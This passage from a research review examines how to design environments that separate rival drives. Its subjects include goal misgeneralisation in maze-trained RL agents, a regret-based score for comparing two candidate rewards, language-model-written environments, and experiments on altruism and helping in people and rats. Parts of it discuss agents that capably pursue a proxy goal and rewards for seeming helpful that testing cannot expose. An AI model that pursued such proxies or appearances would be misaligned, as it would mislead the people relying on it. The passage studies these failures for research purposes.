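This holds because pursuing the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so the average loss in training is at most α. For example, suppose 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, a mouse that runs to the corner loses more than 0.5 in each of those mazes, and training tolerates an average loss of 0.02. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is within the tolerance. If the cheese is never in the corner after training,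 the same mouse loses more than 0.5.

The theorem shows only that training can end this way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly concludes, for a more general class of agents, that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that capably pursues the wrong one.

The second theorem concerns training against an adversary that always finds the mix of levels with the highest regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then for every possible mix of levels Λ,

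$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda)\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda)-\varepsilon$$

An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. Conversely, any policy with a regret of at most ε on every mix has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

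### What happened in the mazes

The researchers used three kinds of maze and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The table shows roughly how large the share had to be before agents trained on random levels learned the intended goal.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
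| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The agents were still competent below these shares. They performed well in non-distinguishing levels and went efficiently to the corner or the dish in distinguishing ones.

Regret-based training usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every version succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return, succeeded in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. It did so by filling its store with variations on the rare distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, even 1.5 billion steps of training on random levels didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

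The adversaries failed in some cases. Exact regret can be computed in a small maze, where a program can find the shortest path to the cheese, but rarely elsewhere. A more realistic method estimates regret as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its recent average. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random levels. The distinguishing levels there have ten keys but only three chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return by luck. Until it does, the program underestimates the regret.

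The search can also fail when distinguishing levels never appear. In the main experiments, edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so the adversary had nothing to start from when the share of distinguishing levels was zero. When edits could move the cheese, ACCEL succeeded even at a share of zero. Maps of the trained agents' performance also showed cheese positions where an otherwise reliable mouse failed.

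Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two assumptions behind this approach: the agent must be able to train in distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them, and the reward must be reliable in those levels. The second is often harder to meet. If a designer wants a helpful agent but rewards it for seeming helpful, searching for regret will never reveal the mistake, because the agent has no regret under the reward it receives.

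A tester who wrote both candidate rewards doesn't face that difficulty, since each reward is correct by definition for its own agent. But the first assumption still matters, because a simulator that can't represent an unseen act of kindness can't generate a level that tests for one.

### A score for two candidates

An adversary in ordinary training compares an agent with the best possible agent under the same reward. To test rival hypotheses, we need to compare two agents trained under different rewards, neither of which is the true one. A good level is one where both agents are competent but behave differently.

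We can build a score for this from the definition of regret. It is a construction from that definition and does not come from a published method. Let W reward another person's welfare and A reward approval, and let π_W and π_A be the best policies for each in level θ. Each agent's loss is what it would give up, by its own reward, if it had to behave like the other:

$$L_W(\theta)=V^W(\pi_W;\theta)-V^W(\pi_A;\theta)$$

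$$L_A(\theta)=V^A(\pi_A;\theta)-V^A(\pi_W;\theta)$$

The first loss is the regret of the approval-driven policy under W, and the second is the regret of the welfare-driven policy under A. The simplest score is their sum. Neither loss can be negative as long as each policy is optimal for its own reward.

Adding a constant to a reward or applying potential-based shaping doesn't change its loss, so rewards that differ only in those ways can't show up as rivals in the search. But doubling a reward doubles its loss, so we should first scale both rewards so that their returns run from 0 to 1 over the whole range of levels.

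Suppose two people need help at opposite ends of a corridor and the agent has time to reach only one. The first is alone and in serious trouble, and helping them earns a reward of 1 under W and 0 under A. The second is in minor trouble in front of a crowd, and helping them earns 0.4 under W and 1 under A. The agent can reach the second person on its third move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the losses depend on how far away the first person is.

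| Moves to reach the lone person | Welfare-driven agent's loss | Approval-driven agent's loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 1.30 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| 11 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 12 moves, the lone person is so far away that the welfare-driven agent also goes to the crowd, and we can't use the level to tell the candidate drives apart.

A high score guarantees that the agents behave differently, because if they behaved identically, they would earn the same return under either reward and both losses would be zero. When returns lie between 0 and 1, neither loss can exceed the total variation distance between the two agents' behaviour, which is the most that swapping one agent for the other can change the probability of any event. So if either loss is 0.81, an observer who knows how both agents behave can, at least 90% of the time, tell which one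 they are watching from a single episode.

The reverse doesn't hold, because agents can behave differently in a level with a low score. If one agent walks round the left side of a table to reach a friend and the other walks round the right, the score is zero when the routes are equally long. This is appropriate, since the difference is an accident of training that a second run might reverse. But the score also misses real differences when little is at stake. If one gift earns the welfare-driven agent 0.01 more than another gift but earns the approval-driven agent 0.01 less, perfect maximisers would always choose differently, yet the score would be only 0.02. An information criterion would detect this difference, provided we knew how reliably the agents maximise.

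The score can also depend on how we break ties between policies that are equally good under one hypothesis. In the earlier choice between an open and an anonymous gift, π_W could be either policy, and the loss under A depends on which one we train. It is safest to use the pair of best policies that disagree least, although the gift choice then scores zero, and the score doesn't reflect what we could learn from an anonymous gift.

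The sum can be high even when only one agent has much to lose. In the third row of the table, at 11 moves, it is still 0.83, but nearly all of that comes from the approval-driven agent, and the welfare-driven agent would lose almost nothing by going the other way. If both agents follow the softmax model with a β of 2, the welfare-driven one goes to the lone person 51% of the time at 11 moves and 73% of the time at three moves, while the approval-driven one goes there 17% of the time in both cases. Ranking levels by the smaller loss instead would favour those where both agents have a strong reason to act as they do. The smaller loss also limits the Bayesian regret maximised by ED-BIRL, the method that picks mazes for a demonstrator. With two equally likely rewards, that regret can never exceed half the smaller loss.

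### What the search costs

Both losses require the best policy for each reward in each level, and a learning agent must be trained to find each policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' shortest training runs took about 40 minutes each on one A100 graphics processor. Training two new agents for that long in each of 1,000 candidate levels would take more than 1,300 processor-hours, slightly more than all of their main experiments combined.

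Training one agent per reward across a wide range of levels, then running both on each new level, takes much less compute than retraining them for every level. Five candidate drives make ten pairs to compare but need only five agents. The search is also more stable because the agents no longer change while the adversary looks for levels.

An agent may not have learned the level it is playing, and this sometimes shows up in the losses. If the approval-driven agent earns more welfare than the welfare-driven one, L_W is negative, which is impossible for a properly trained pair. The experimenter can then train both agents further in that level and score it again. It is harder to detect a level that only one agent can navigate, perhaps because of a quirk in training. Such a level would score highly without revealing a difference in drives, much like the tasks that PAIRED's adversary gave its two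 agents. Training several agents on each reward, and keeping only levels where every pair disagrees, would remove most of these levels.

The search can also reject a good level because both agents learned the same habit in training. This might happen if people in trouble nearly always had an audience in the training levels. Each candidate may therefore need its own adversary during training, before the search for test levels begins.

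How easily an agent can perceive something also affects which goal it learns. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse received six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With only one copy of the dish's position, even training on random levels became fairly robust. Onlookers may be easier to perceive than another person's relief, and a simulation that encodes the two differently could bias both agents towards the same habit.

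When there are few enough levels to try them all, no search is needed. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of objects. The 24 objects made 276 pairs, and each agent faced every pair 100 times.

The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. A single score for each object, fitted to three-quarters of the pairs, predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then another, the preference for the first object's features persisted, and reversing the order could change the result considerably. Agents with the same latest reward can therefore choose differently because of earlier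 training, so two candidates should go through the same training stages and differ only in the reward under test.

### How the search goes wrong

The most common problem is a poor estimate of regret. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined the two estimates that most methods relied on, using 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task. One takes the best return so far in a level and subtracts the return the agent expects. The other averages the amounts by which things go better than the agent expected. Neither reliably identified levels the agent could solve only sometimes. The first tended to rise slightly with the agent's success rate, so it often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the agent's expectations are inaccurate, because a robot that sees only its surroundings can't judge well how an episode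 will end.

Their alternative is to score a level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Their method tests the agent on thousands of random levels, then trains it on the most learnable ones and some random ones. This produced more robust agents than the regret-based methods in all four test domains. A score close to true regret did about as well in the single-robot task, but only when the researchers first removed unsolvable levels.

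Learnability is a good criterion for choosing levels to train candidate agents on, but a bad one for choosing levels to test them on. An agent that succeeds half the time often fails for lack of skill, so we can infer little from its failures about what it was trying to do. In a test level, each agent should nearly always get what its own reward favours.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new approximation to regret that is better at identifying challenging levels. It combines this with a generator that gets more frequent feedback as it builds a level, and the advantage over earlier methods grows with the size of the environment. Earlier guarantees hold only if the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, which nothing ensures. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*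 (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that provably settles on a locally good policy without that assumption. It beat earlier methods in two of three environments, although the tested version relaxes some of the proof's assumptions.

Even with perfect estimates of regret, the search could run into what Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call regret stagnation. Suppose an agent in a T-shaped maze can't see which arm holds the reward. Whatever it does, it will be wrong in one of two identical-looking levels, so its regret stays high even though it has nothing left to learn. An adversary that maximizes only regret will keep choosing these mazes and ignore ordinary ones where the agent could still improve.

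They demonstrated this with 64 levers, one of them correct. In some levels the agent could see which lever was correct, and in others it had to guess for ten times the stakes. A standard regret-based method trained the agent almost entirely on the guessing levels, and the agent then failed even when it could see the correct lever. Their method sets aside levels that look the same as ones the adversary has already used, and the agent trained with it solved every level where the correct lever was visible. They acknowledge that stagnation was not a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because regret estimates were so rough.

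Tests of social motives would often include hidden information. A helper beside a one-way mirror can't know whether anyone is behind it, so an approval-driven agent will sometimes regret its choice however well it has learned. The two-candidate score still works if both agents have the same limited view and we average over the levels they can't tell apart, because it compares the agents with each other rather than with someone who can see through the mirror.

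Finally, a level can score highly because two simulated agents behave very differently in it, yet be useless for comparing them with people because no person could ever be in that situation. The score does not rule out a crowd that vanishes every second step, or a friend who recovers only if the helper walks in circles. One remedy is to let the adversary vary only what a laboratory or an online game could reproduce, such as who can see whom, how far away people are and whether there is a way out. This restriction may exclude the levels that discriminate best. Running the search with and without it would show how much discrimination is lost.

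### Environments written by language models

A list of adjustable parameters limits the search to situations that the programmer thought of, but language models can write new environments as code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, Agent World Model, which divides an environment into a database that tracks its state, a set of tools the agent can use and criteria for success. Language models write each part in turn and correct the parts that don't work.

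Other systems adapt the environments to the agent. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, citing evidence that the usual regret estimates track learnability poorly. *COvolve* (2026) uses language models to write increasingly difficult environments and policies that solve them, with the environment writer and the policy writer competing in a zero-sum game. AI agents may soon design the search methods too. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator of billions of research problems for such agents, including problems on improving unsupervised environment design.

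None of these systems searches for levels where two drives disagree, but the two-candidate score could replace difficulty. An experimenter could ask a language model for situations in which a kind person and a vain person would act differently, have it write each one as a playable level, and score the levels with trained agents. Because language models learn from human writing, their proposals would probably be less bizarre than those of a random generator. They would also tend to resemble tests people have already thought of, such as the anonymous gift, so it would be worth making random edits to the highest-scoring levels, as ACCEL does.

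Environments should still be scored using agents trained on the candidate rewards. When a language model writes policies directly, as in *COvolve*, an experimenter can read the code and see whether it checks for onlookers. But such a policy reflects the model's prediction of what a vain person would do, and the experiment is meant to test whether a reward for approval would teach an agent to behave that way.

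Learned world models, which are trained on recordings to predict what happens next, are another possible source of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention them as a way to train in a very wide range of situations. In tests of social drives, they could make onlookers and people in need react as recorded people did, rather than as a programmer guessed they would. But a world model is least reliable in situations unlike its recordings, and a search for disagreement will tend to favour such situations, because sympathy and the desire for approval lead to the same behaviour in much of ordinary life. If the model wrongly predicts that people thank a helper they never saw, an approval-driven agent will learn to help in secret, and the level will seem unable to separate the two drives.

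## How have experimenters separated rival motives in people and animals?

Psychologists built environments to discriminate between rival motives long before anyone simulated those motives in them. They changed a feature of the situation that would affect behavior under one motive but not the other. Researchers have used this method to study why people help strangers, repay trust and explore, and why rats free trapped rats. In most of these cases, addressing one rival explanation revealed another.

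### Concern for the sufferer or relief from watching

C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, spent decades testing whether people ever help for someone else's sake. According to *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), the orthodox view in Western thought is that they don't. Batson's alternative, the empathy-altruism hypothesis, is that feeling empathy for someone produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person (Batson and Shaw, *Evidence for Altruism*, 1991).

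The first rival explanation was that people help others in order to end their own discomfort at watching them suffer. Leaving would also end that discomfort, so Batson and his colleagues varied how easy it was to leave.

In their first experiment, published in 1981, 44 female students watched a young woman called Elaine, who appeared to be receiving electric shocks. After two of the ten planned rounds, the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students had agreed to watch only those two rounds, so they could refuse and leave, while the others would have to watch all ten if they refused. To vary empathy, the experimenters showed each student a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look either very similar to the student's own or very different.

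A second experiment, with 48 students, used a placebo to vary empathy. Some students believed the pill would make them uneasy, so they blamed it for their distress and took their remaining feelings to be concern for Elaine. Others believed it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so they attributed their concern to the pill and took their remaining feelings to be distress. The table shows how many students offered to take the shocks.

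| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, low empathy | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| First experiment, high empathy | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Second experiment, low empathy | 4 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Second experiment, high empathy | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Students with little empathy mostly left when they could, as people would if they only wanted relief from watching. Students with a lot of empathy helped at least as often when leaving was easy as when it was hard. The groups were small. If the exit made no difference to low-empathy students, differences in helping this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time in the first experiment and 5% in the second. The evidence is stronger because two quite different ways of varying empathy gave the same pattern.

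The high-empathy students didn't behave like agents driven only by Byrnes's Sympathy Reward, so on his theory another drive, such as Approval Reward, must have kept them there.

### One selfish motive after another

The exit removed only one selfish motive for helping. In-Mind's *Altruism* lists others, such as feeling good about oneself, escaping guilt and shame, and winning praise. Leaving doesn't relieve a student's guilt about not helping Elaine, so the 1981 design can't separate the desire to escape guilt from concern for her.

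Batson and others tested these rival motives separately. To find out whether people help to win praise, they asked students to spend time with a lonely newcomer and arranged that neither she nor the experimenter would learn of a refusal. High-empathy students still offered more help than low-empathy ones. As with the anonymous gift, they may have acted for imagined approval.

To test whether people helped only to avoid guilt, experimenters gave them an excuse not to help, such as the news that most other people had refused. Low-empathy people took the excuse, but high-empathy people mostly helped anyway. To test whether people helped for the warm glow of having done so, experimenters told some who were expecting to help that the victim no longer needed it. High-empathy people were as pleased by this news as when they provided the relief themselves.

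In 1987, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed a subtler rival explanation, that empathy makes people sad and they help to cheer themselves up. High-empathy participants helped less when they received unexpected money or praise before the request. But the money or praise may also have distracted them from the victim and so weakened their empathy. Batson's group replied with experiments in which some participants expected something else to cheer them up soon. High-empathy participants with this expectation helped just as much as those without it.

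People might also help for the pleasure of seeing someone's relief, which is close to the positive side of Sympathy Reward. Batson's group told some participants that they would never hear how the person in need got on. That reduced helping among people with little empathy, but not among those with a lot.

Cialdini's group then suggested that empathy goes along with "oneness", a sense that the other person is partly oneself. In their data, empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help once they controlled for oneness. But Cialdini's group had mostly asked people to imagine situations. Batson's group reported that empathy's effect did not depend on oneness. Oneness is harder to test than praise or relief because it isn't a consequence of helping that an experimenter can remove.

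Leaving the room was also an imperfect escape in the original design, because participants might keep thinking about the victim. Two later experiments led some participants to expect that they would soon forget about her, and those with high empathy still helped.

Batson's group also found that when they made the shocks sound much worse, even people who felt more concern than distress were more likely to help if leaving was hard than if it was easy. Real concern for others may therefore give way to concern for oneself when helping would be painful enough.

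The main weakness of this series is that most of the experiments removed only one selfish motive at a time. Someone who helps partly to avoid guilt and partly to win praise might still help when only one of those motives is removed. The evidence is therefore stronger against each selfish explanation alone than against several working together.

### Why do rats free trapped rats?

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, put a rat in an arena where its cagemate was shut in a narrow tube. The free rat could tip the tube's door open from outside. After 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats were opening it reliably, and they took about a week on average to learn. Only five of 40 did so in the control groups, where the tube was empty, held a toy rat, or was empty with a free cagemate behind a screen.

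The researchers attributed the rats' door-opening to empathy, but a rat that frees its cagemate also gets company. The original procedure made this easy to learn, even for a rat that failed to open the door in time, because the experimenter then opened it halfway and the two rats spent the rest of the session together.

To test this, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues rearranged the apparatus so that the trapped rat could leave only into a separate compartment. Nine rats that had learned to open the door in the first arena spent 56 days in the second. The tube held a cagemate for about half that time and was empty for the rest. The rats kept opening the door when the tube held a cagemate and gradually stopped when it was empty.

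But *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* points out that these rats had already learned in the first arena that opening the door brought company. Alan Silberberg and his colleagues therefore repeated the test in 2014 with untrained rats. When a free rat touched the front of the tube, a door at the back opened and let the trapped rat into a space farther away. Rats that began with this arrangement did not learn to open the door.

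Silberberg's group then disconnected the door so that rats that had learned to open it by touch no longer could. A rat that wants to free its companion should eventually stop touching the door, but these rats continued. The more time a rat spent near the tube, the more often it opened the door, so some openings may have been a by-product of wanting to be close. This could also explain why rats in the 2011 experiment stopped opening an empty tube, since they had less reason to stay near it.

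Trapped rats also often went back into the tube after their release. Silberberg's group suggested that the tube is frightening only while it is new, and that afterwards both animals simply want to be near each other. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, including Silberberg, followed this up in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (2024) by locking each hamster in a tube for 15 minutes in each of four sessions. The hamsters kept entering the tube and spent more time near it than expected by chance.

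If being trapped isn't distressing, an empathic rat has no distress to relieve. But the hamster results may not apply to rats, and the 2011 recordings suggest some distress. About 15% of the sound samples taken with a trapped rat contained alarm calls, compared with 3–5% for empty tubes and toys. The calls were most common in the first three days, which fits Silberberg's idea that the fear wears off.

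Later experiments have not settled the matter. Heslin and Brown (2021) let rats choose between interacting with another rat and releasing one, and found no preference for releasing. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, trained rats to open the door before introducing a cagemate. The rats then opened it sooner and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube. This would be expected whether they were motivated by empathy or by a desire for contact.

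Other studies have proposed rival motives that have little to do with the trapped animal's feelings. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* tested whether rats would keep opening the box with no rat in it. They did, and the researchers concluded that learning the task could itself be a motive. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest* attributes similar behaviour in mice to interest in the restraining device.

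Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues also acknowledged that their rats might have been trying to end their own distress. They could not test this in either arena, because the free rat had nowhere else to go. In 2019 Carvalheiro and colleagues added an exit to a dark compartment, which rats prefer to bright open space. All but one of the rats with an exit still learned to free the cagemate, but they took longer to open the door than rats without an exit. The rats may therefore have partly wanted to get away, though the dark compartment could also have slowed them just because it was a pleasant place to sit. Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Motivations for Helping Behavior in Rodents*, adapted this apparatus for three further experiments with 108 rats, treating empathy, relief of the rat's own distress and desire for contact as the main possible motives.

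The best-known part of the 2011 study, in which rats freed a cagemate and left it some chocolate, is weaker evidence about motives than it seems. The free rats opened a tube of chocolate and a tube with a cagemate equally quickly. They ate 3.5 of the five chocolate chips on average, compared with 4.8 when the second tube was empty. But a rat could open both tubes, so it never had to give up the chocolate to free its companion. It could also have opened the chocolate first and finished it. Rats often didn't, which is some evidence that they valued the cagemate's release, though they could have valued it for the company.

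### Guilt or fairness?

People who repay trust may dislike disappointing others (guilt aversion) or dislike unequal outcomes (inequity aversion). In an ordinary trust game, an investor hands over some money, the experimenter multiplies it, and a trustee decides how much to return. An investor who hands over everything probably expects half of the multiplied sum back, which is also the fair share, so both motives lead the trustee to return half.

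van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, separated them by hiding one fact from the investor. The investor always believed that the experimenter multiplied the investment by four. The real multiplier was four in half the rounds, two in a quarter and six in a quarter, and only the trustee knew which. If the investor sends all ten tokens, the trustee should return the following amounts.

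| Trustee's motive | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 4 | Multiplier 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt aversion | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Inequity aversion | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Moral opportunism | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Greed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A guilt-averse trustee always returns what the investor expects, even if that means giving up everything when the multiplier is two. A moral opportunist follows whichever of the two principles is cheaper in that round. The researchers fitted all four patterns with one formula for the trustee's satisfaction:

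$$U=\Theta\,\pi-(1-\Theta)\,\min(\text{guilt}+\Phi,\ \text{inequity}-\Phi)$$

Here π is the share of the multiplied investment that the trustee keeps, and Θ measures greed. When Φ is zero, the trustee applies whichever principle is less burdensome. A negative Φ favours guilt aversion, and a positive Φ favours inequity aversion.

Of 57 students, 24 were mainly inequity-averse, 21 were moral opportunists, seven were greedy and only five were guilt-averse. Repeating the experiment with 102 people produced a very similar distribution. van Baar and colleagues suggest that some behaviour that earlier studies attributed to guilt aversion came from inequity aversion.

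The students played in a brain scanner, which provided a second way to tell the motives apart. When the multiplier was four, people with the same strategy had similar patterns of brain activity, even though the different strategies led to much the same choices. In 19 of the 21 opportunists, brain activity looked more like that of inequity-averse people when the multiplier was two, and more like that of guilt-averse people when it was six. This suggests that opportunists switch principles, but the guilt-averse pattern is based on only five people.

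The choices may not have been quite identical either. If an investor sends five tokens and keeps five, the fair return under the formula is 7.5 tokens and the expected return is 10, even with a multiplier of four. The difference between the groups' actual returns in those rounds was not significant, but it was not far from it, so slightly different choices could account for a little of the difference in brain activity.

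The game also depends on trustees believing the instructions. *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, which used the same game, excluded two of its 104 participants because they didn't believe the instructions.

A trustee who wants the investor's good opinion would act like a guilt-averse one and return 20 tokens in every round, because the investor judges the return without knowing the real multiplier. The players were anonymous, which weakens the desire for approval but may not remove it. Experimenters could separate the two motives by telling trustees that the investor will learn the multiplier afterwards. When the multiplier is six, a trustee who only wants to meet the investor's original expectation would still return 20, while one who wants to look fair would return 30.

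### What draws people to explore?

Novelty, surprise and information gain can all act as rewards for exploring, and in most environments all three lead an agent to unfamiliar places. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) reports that when participants had to find a goal through a series of images, novelty explained their choices better than surprise or uncertainty did. But in an environment where every action has a predictable result, each of these rewards helps an agent find the goal, so they are hard to distinguish.

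Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, adapted the "noisy TV" problem from machine learning, in which some curious artificial agents get stuck in front of a source of endless random images. The researchers built an environment of 61 images. Three were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, six formed a path towards the goals, and two were traps that sent people back to the start. At each of the other 50, two of the three available actions led to another of the 50 at random, and the third led back to the path.

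The three drives respond differently to that region. In the table, an agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, and p is the agent's own estimate of the probabilities.

| Drive | Reward on arrival | In the random region |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | $-\log p(s')$ | Stays high, because the agent has seen each image only rarely |
| Surprise | $-\log p(s'\mid s,a)$ | Stays high, because nobody can predict the next image |
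| Information gain | $D_{KL}(p_{\text{before}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{after}})$ | Fades as the agent learns that every image is equally likely |

The researchers simulated 500 agents for each of three drives: seeking information, novelty or surprise. All three groups found a goal much faster than agents that moved at random. Over the next four searches, information seekers spent less and less time in the random region, while novelty and surprise seekers spent more. By the last search, more than half of the surprise seekers were still stuck there after 3,000 moves.

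Modirshanechi and colleagues then tested 63 people and analysed 57 of them. Everyone had to find a goal five times, and the environment practically guaranteed that they would reach the same one each time. This goal was worth 4 francs to some people, who had nothing to gain by looking further, and 2 francs to others, who had reason to hope for a better one. The 2-franc group explored the random region most, and their searches did not get shorter. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept returning to the region, even though they could not earn more by doing so.

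To check whether these people were lost, the researchers asked everyone to draw a map at the end. Each link on the path from the traps to the last image before the goal appeared on at least three-quarters of their maps, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly.

The human results didn't exactly match any of the original simulations, because the 2-franc group's searches stayed about the same length instead of growing or shrinking. The simulated agents had perfect memories and got no reward from money, so the researchers fitted more realistic agents that could forget and were rewarded by the francs. Novelty-seeking agents predicted most people's choices best, with information-seeking agents second. When the researchers applied the same comparison to simulated people whose drive they knew, it always identified the correct drive.

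The winning model is far from a full account of exploration. It has 27 adjustable parameters, and its creators describe it more as a summary of the data than as a theory of how people think. It predicted just over 40% of choices in the first search and just over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing.

People may also explore differently when they have a different aim. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants who had to learn how an environment worked usually chose the option they knew less about, but preferred the more familiar one when they were very uncertain about both. *Merits of curiosity* (2024) simulates six candidate drives, including empowerment, a drive to have as much influence as possible over what happens next. The random region that separates novelty from information gain may not separate novelty from empowerment.

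### The changes that recur

These experiments rely on a small set of changes to the situation, and each change leaves some motives untouched.

| Change | Motive it tests | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the audience | Wish for approval | Nobody will learn that a student refused | Imagined approval |
| Offer an exit | Relief of one's own distress | Students need watch only two rounds of shocks | Guilt, or memories of the victim |
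| Hide information | Any motive that depends on someone knowing a fact | The investor doesn't know the multiplier | Other motives that depend on the same fact |
| Raise the cost | Weak motives of any kind | Elaine's shocks sound much worse | Which of two strong motives is at work |
| Block the contact | Desire for company | The freed rat leaves by a separate compartment | Habits learned when contact was possible |

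A useful sixth method is to disconnect the action from its result, as Silberberg's group did with the door. This shows whether an animal is still pursuing the outcome or merely repeating the action.

Experimenters choose each change to an environment to separate particular motives, so a new rival usually needs a new environment. Blocking contact tests whether a rat wants company, but a rat that wants relief from its own distress will open the door whether or not contact follows, as will a rat concerned for the other. The exit separates distress from concern, as it did for drives D and W in the worked example, but a rat that wants company may ignore the exit just as a concerned rat would.

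Combining the changes would account for people who have several selfish motives at once. A student who can refuse in secret, leave, forget and feel excused has few selfish reasons left to help. But five changes, each present or absent, make 32 situations. With 11 people in each, as in Batson's first experiment, a full study would need 352 people. Experimenters could find the few situations worth running by calculating in advance how people with each combination of motives would act.

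## What has been learned by putting candidate drives into simulated agents?

A programmer who writes an agent's reward knows what drives it, so a simulation can show directly what a proposed drive leads an agent to do. Researchers have tried this with a dislike of inequality, concern for a partner's hunger, a caregiver's praise and plain curiosity, and each was enough to produce some kind of social behaviour. It is usually much less clear whether a rival reward would have produced the same behaviour in the same environment.

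### How much will an agent give up to help?

*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) starts with a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. To test this, an observer could send the date to work elsewhere, or could make the shifts longer and see when the volunteer gives up. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried the second approach on simulated agents.

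Their world contains a tall agent and a short one, with red and yellow fruit growing on trees and shrubs. The tall agent can reach and digest all the fruit, but it can't tell the colours apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can reach only the shrubs, and fails in 70% of its attempts to pick from them. The researchers counted a helping event when the short agent tried and failed to get a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked that fruit and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

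A desert between the red fruit and the yellow makes helping harder. The tall agent can live on red fruit, so it needs to cross the desert only to help, and it can't eat on the way. The agents trained with deserts of size 0 to 15 and were tested with sizes 0 to 20, including some they had not encountered in training.

The tall agent's reward included a penalty for being better off than its companion:

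$$r'_{\text{tall}}=r_{\text{tall}}-\beta\,\max(\tilde r_{\text{tall}}-\tilde r_{\text{short}},\,0)$$

Here r is the reward from eating, r̃ is a running total of recent meals that fades by 2.5% a step, and β sets the size of the agent's penalty for being ahead. The researchers trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert grew, the agent with β at 0.75 consistently helped more than the one at 0.5, and the one at 0.25 stopped helping.

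This is early work, and the researchers draw no conclusion about the agents' morality. An agent that keeps helping when it must give up a lot to do so may be insensitive to sacrifices of every kind. To rule this out, the researchers would have to increase the sacrifice required for something morally neutral and check that the agent stops doing it. They didn't run that control, and they doubt that their agents would act differently if the short agent weren't there. They released a version of the world in Melting Pot 2.0, a public collection of multi-agent environments, so others can add the control.

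The three agents also had the same drive at different strengths, so the experiment didn't compare rival drives. While the tall agent is ahead, the penalty equals β times its own recent meals minus β times the short agent's. An agent that simply valued the short agent's meals would therefore have the same reason to help. The two drives can be distinguished only when the tall agent is behind, because the penalty is then zero and an inequality-averse agent has no reason to help. In the world as built, the tall agent can eat everything and is probably ahead most of the time. A world where the short agent eats well but still can't reach its favourite fruit would make that comparison possible.

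Another problem is that, under the formula, a higher β makes the tall agent's own meals worth less to it while it is ahead. Crossing the desert mainly means missing meals, so the most helpful agent may have given up less, by its own reward, than the least helpful one. The tall agent also sees only nine squares ahead, so a wide desert can keep the short agent out of view as well as making the tall agent miss more meals to reach it. This limited view can't explain why the three agents differed, but it may explain part of the fall in helping.

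### Altruism or a dislike of inequality?

Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making*, gave agents two social terms at once. Social value orientation is psychologists' name for how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes. In their version, an agent's reward is

$$r=r_s+w_o\,r_o-w_i\,|r_s-r_o|$$

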